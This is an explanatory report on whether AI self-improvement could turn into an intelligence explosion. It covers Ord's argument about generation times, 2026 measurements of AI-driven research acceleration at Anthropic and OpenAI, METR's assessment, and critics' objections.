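An AI has to finish an improvement before the improved version can start on the next one. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time. He shows that it determines whether growth can be singular, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. The standard growth equation has no generation time because it treats improvement as continuous.

Suppose every round takes three months, so that four rounds fit into a year and forty into a decade. Each round adds a finite amount, so the AI's ability is finite on every date, however large the gains are. For example, let the first round double its ability, the second multiply it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256, with each factor the square of the one before. After a year the AI is 32,768 times as capable, and after two years the multiple has 77 digits but is still finite. The same holds if rounds get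 shorter but never drop below some minimum, even one second.

Now suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Even if each round adds only one unit of ability, the total passes every finite level by the end of the second year.

| Time since the start | Three-month rounds completed | Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ … year completed |
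|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 1 |
| 1.5 years | 6 | 2 |
| 1.75 years | 7 | 3 |
| 2 years | 8 | Infinitely many |

The shrinking rounds stay behind until less than three days before the end of the second year. By then they have to be extremely short, and the twentieth would take only a minute.

For progress to become infinite by some date, the lengths of the rounds must add up to a finite time. Rounds that shrink towards zero can still take infinitely long in total, as they do if they last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … of a year, and then only finitely many fit before any date. The gains must also add up to infinity, which they don't if each is half the size of the last.

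Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum.

### Extremely fast growth without a singularity

Ord shows that when rounds have a fixed length, growth faster than exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date, although the standard equation gives the impression that it always does. In his example, an AI measure grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30 percent, and so on. It would increase about 310-fold in the first year and a further 260,000-fold in the second, but would still be finite on every later date.

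Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades, and improving a model's main training takes months. An AI can, in seconds, rewrite the software that connects it to its tools, but the gains from doing only this would soon run out. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened each generation, become exponential at a very fast rate once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off.

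That exponential phase could be fast enough to transform the world. If each round made an AI 50 percent better, three-month rounds would make it about 5 times better in a year, one-month rounds about 130 times, and one-week rounds over a billion times. Even a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress each year. Ord's result is therefore a weak reason to expect a manageable pace, though it is a good objection to the few people who extend a curve to infinity.

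The length of each cycle raises a problem for forecasts that rely on the standard equation. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, by which point software efficiency is doubling roughly every two weeks. If a cycle still took three months, each one would have to make the software about a hundred times as efficient to keep up that pace.

### How long rounds take in 2026

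Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more, though their source is from July 2025. At that length, a company could complete at most four full rounds a year, even if it did nothing else. Researchers also need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which gives no figure.

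New models can appear more often than this. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra in September. But a company can develop several models at once, so a two-month gap between releases doesn't mean a full round took two months.

Developers can also shorten the rounds. They can keep improving a model after its main training instead of starting again each time, and they can use more efficient algorithms to train faster. If efficiency quadruples, a company could halve the length of its next training run and still do the equivalent of twice as much training. Eth and Davidson think such workarounds could allow progress to keep accelerating, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far the workarounds can go.

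Measuring growth for a while can't settle whether it will become singular, because that depends on how the rounds and gains continue. Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and its later training on tasks with checkable answers.

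## What automated AI research has done to the pace so far

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how AI is changing their own research. Some measure how much of the work AI does, others measure how much faster researchers get results, and a few measure whether AI is improving faster. A large change in one doesn't imply a large change in the others. For example, AI could write nearly all of a company's code without speeding up its research, if engineers spent the time they saved checking that code. Researchers could also work twice as fast without AI improving any faster, if each advance took twice as much work.

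### How much of the work AI does

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company approved for its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic counts only production code that it can trace to Claude. The rest includes Claude's untraced code and code generated by ordinary programs, so people typed less than 20 percent. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

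Companies count AI-generated code differently. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. Anthropic's share was still tiny at the time. Google's figure was probably so much higher because it also counted the short completions that engineers accept as they type, not because Google was that far ahead.

The amount of work AI does with little help is more relevant to an intelligence explosion. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1 percent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. These percentages depend on how a company divides research into pieces and how much guidance it counts as high-level, so 26 percent at another company might mean something else. The rise within Anthropic is more informative, if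 the company counted the same way both times.

OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its agents already work 24.8 hours, or 3.1 eight-hour days, for every day its human researchers work, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't make research 3.1 times as productive. Several agents can run at once, and an agent that works for eight hours and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

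Agents still fail often. In November, OpenAI reported that they finish 46 percent of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). In the September data, people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, and the success rates excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, as The Rundown AI noted at the time.

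In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to make a program that trains a small model run as fast as possible. The best Claude model made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. AI does best on tasks like this one, where the goal is fixed and the result can be timed.

The other test measured judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to what the researcher did 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best of April 2026. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent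 of the time.

### How much faster researchers get results

If AI took over 26 percent of the work completely and nothing else changed, people would finish the rest in 74 percent of the time, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with the work people still supervise, or smaller, because explaining a task and checking the result take time.

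The most reliable way to measure whether AI speeds up work is a randomized trial. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who listed 246 real tasks, typically of about two hours each. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

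The trial tested early-2025 AI tools on people who knew their projects extremely well and needed little help. Staff at AI companies have more practice with AI than the participants had. A company's progress could also depend more on a few researchers who gain a great deal than on the average gain.

METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, but both results were compatible with no effect. The bigger problem was that many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some refused to take part. These were probably the tasks and people that AI helped most. METR concluded in February 2026 that the true speedup was probably larger than measured and that the experiment needed a different design.

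Nobody has published a trial of this kind from inside a leading AI company, so the evidence there comes mostly from surveys and counts of output. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its model Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's first trial, the developers' impressions were wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting for an error of that size would reduce 4 to 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same error here, but it shows that such answers are weak evidence. In May METR made a similar criticism of a different staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, citing its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

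Anthropic's engineers approved 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and METR (2026) agrees that the amount of code is hard to translate into research progress. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, shows why the increase is puzzling. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and each piece still took them as long to plan and test, then making the writing instant would only double their output. To produce 8 times as much, they must also spend less time planning and testing each piece, either because AI does much of that work or because the extra code needs less of it.

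Some of the extra code seems to be work that nobody would have bothered with before. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff said this of 27 percent of the work they did with Claude. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but they didn't save four years of research, because no one would have spent that long on them.

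The number of experiments is a closer measure of the pace of research. At OpenAI, the number per researcher running experiments reached a record in August, but the company also had more computing power by then, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures have risen.

### Whether AI is improving faster

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of many tests has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Before that, models that didn't reason at length gained about 6 points a year. So progress on the index sped up once, when reasoning models appeared, and has not sped up since.

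Changing the units could turn this straight line into a curve, but it could not create or remove a sudden bend, as long as the conversion between the two scales is smooth. If the line becomes twice as steep at a certain date, it does so at the same date on the new scale. Looking for a bend is therefore a better test than asking whether the curve looks exponential.

METR ran such a test on Anthropic's own version of the index. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are probably improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)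 gives the main result as a slope 1.9 times as steep as before.

| Analysis | Pace since the change, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| One reader's fit, with a one-time jump allowed | 1.63 times after the jump |

Part of the increase may be a single jump. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year, then releases a much larger model that adds 8 points at once, and afterwards continues at 15 a year. In the year of the jump it gains 23 points and seems to be moving 1.5 times as fast, but the next year it is back at the old pace. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, may have been such a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public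 models could reasonably see one jump and no other change. That explanation is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader who redrew METR's graph (dprkay, 2026) found that a jump followed by a steeper line fitted the data quite well, and that the line was still 1.63 times as steep as before.

The cause of the speedup is harder to establish than the speedup itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) summarizes the reasoning. Lifland and colleagues convert METR's guess into a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone, which is about the number one gets by attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI (2^0.8 is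 1.74).

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the company's private report was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. These figures hardly contradict the public statement, but "about 2" would have been more informative.

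Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold, though she works at METR and did not see the removed evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

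METR's finding is good evidence that progress at one leading company sped up in 2026, and moderately good evidence that AI was the main cause. It is much weaker evidence of how large the speedup was, and it mostly covers tasks with clear answers.

### How strong the loop is

Five weeks before METR's assessment appeared, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the data showed no runaway acceleration. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, because each advance takes more resources than the last and better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. He still expects AI to improve very quickly, and he admits that he may be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

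Naam's reading of the trend was defensible with the public data of September, but it looks weaker after METR's work on unreleased models. His argument about the strength of the loop still holds, because handing research over to AI can speed it up even if the loop is too weak to keep accelerating by itself. If returns to research are below 1, progress still gets faster as AI's share of the work rises from 1 percent towards 100, because millions of artificial researchers join in. Once AI does everything, there is no more work to hand over, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows progress down again. The acceleration of 2026 is as consistent with such a temporary speed-up as with an explosion.

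Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He treats METR's result as strong evidence that AI will take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Whether it does depends on how much research a better model adds and how much that research improves the next model.

The factor of 5 to 10 is also very uncertain. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, each point on Epoch AI's index makes AI research 9 percent more productive, compared with the 15 percent required. On those numbers, the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times as strong as it is.

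### Tasks that nobody can easily check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Most tests of automated research use tasks with checkable answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on those tasks and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. The researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

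They also argue that people and organizations will adapt to AI more slowly than AI improves. This is a good reason to expect AI's effects on society to lag behind its abilities. It applies less to AI research, where the companies that build the tools are also the first to use them. It still applies there to some extent, since Anthropic's engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are impressive, but they don't resolve the objection about open-ended work. In May, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that anyone can check the counterexample very quickly, but that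 a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Proofs of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture and of the exact exponent of matrix multiplication followed in November.

These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people already know. But a proof is the clearest example of a checkable answer, and people had stated each problem long before. AI research also requires a lot of a different skill, deciding which questions are worth asking.

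The Remote Labor Index is better evidence against a growing chasm. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at first. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

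No simple program can grade freelance projects, so progress on them shows that AI is clearly getting better at tasks without a checkable answer. The gap between these tasks and checkable ones may still be widening, because AI is improving so quickly on the checkable ones. Unlike many research projects, a freelance project also comes with a client who knows roughly what they want. The best model still falls short on more than half of the freelance projects.

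### The claim that self-improvement has never been observed

At the end of November 2025, Mohamed El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of the process Good had described. He argued that no system had shown sustained, open-ended improvement of itself without people, and that human researchers had produced every major new design. He added that progress had not suddenly accelerated and that each gain was costing more money than the last.

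His evidence that progress had not sped up was weak even then. He calculated the line of "observed" progress in his graph from the growth in training compute, not from test results. His formula turns steady growth in compute into a straight line, so the line could not have shown a speedup from better software. As evidence of rising costs, he compared research spending with gains on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but by then the best models were scoring around 90 percent and had little room left to improve.

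A year later, the claim is true only if self-improvement means an AI building its own successor without people. No AI has done this, and people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which systems to scale up. In the broader sense of AI doing part of the work of building better AI, and then doing that work better, self-improvement is happening at Anthropic and probably at OpenAI.

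In April 2026 Anthropic also published a small example of agents running almost all of a research project, on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't transfer well to full-sized models. This work goes well beyond what El Louadi described, though he could fairly reply that it is not open-ended.

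### What the start of an explosion would look like

In an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress would keep rising. On METR's published graph, Anthropic's scores have lately risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the old pace, which implies that they rose by about 15 a year before. If they are still rising by 29 points a year at the end of 2027, the speedup of 2026 was a one-time increase. If they are rising by 60, and compute has grown no faster than before, the further speedup would be hard to explain without a feedback loop. Smaller changes would be hard to detect. A rise from 1.9 to 2.5 times the old pace, for example, would be within the margin of error of METR's first measurement.

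A more direct measure would be how much compute a company needs to reach a fixed level of ability. If that amount halves in less and less time, software progress is accelerating, whatever the company spends on chips. Chan and colleagues project that after full automation, software efficiency would first double in 4.5 months, then in 3.4 and then in 2.6, which gives a specific pattern to look for.

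Public models are not enough for either test, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Chan and colleagues therefore want leading companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their models improve and how they divide their research spending. They also want independent auditors inside the companies. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic come close to this, but one visit gives only one estimate of the pace. Showing that the pace keeps rising would take several estimates made in the same way.

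The tests on open-ended work could give an earlier warning. If expert reviewers began to accept the agents' papers, or if models regularly improved on a researcher's good decisions as well as the bad ones, AI would be taking over the part of the work that now limits automation most. The share of code that AI writes is nearly useless as a warning, because it is already above 80 percent and can't pass 100 however fast research goes.
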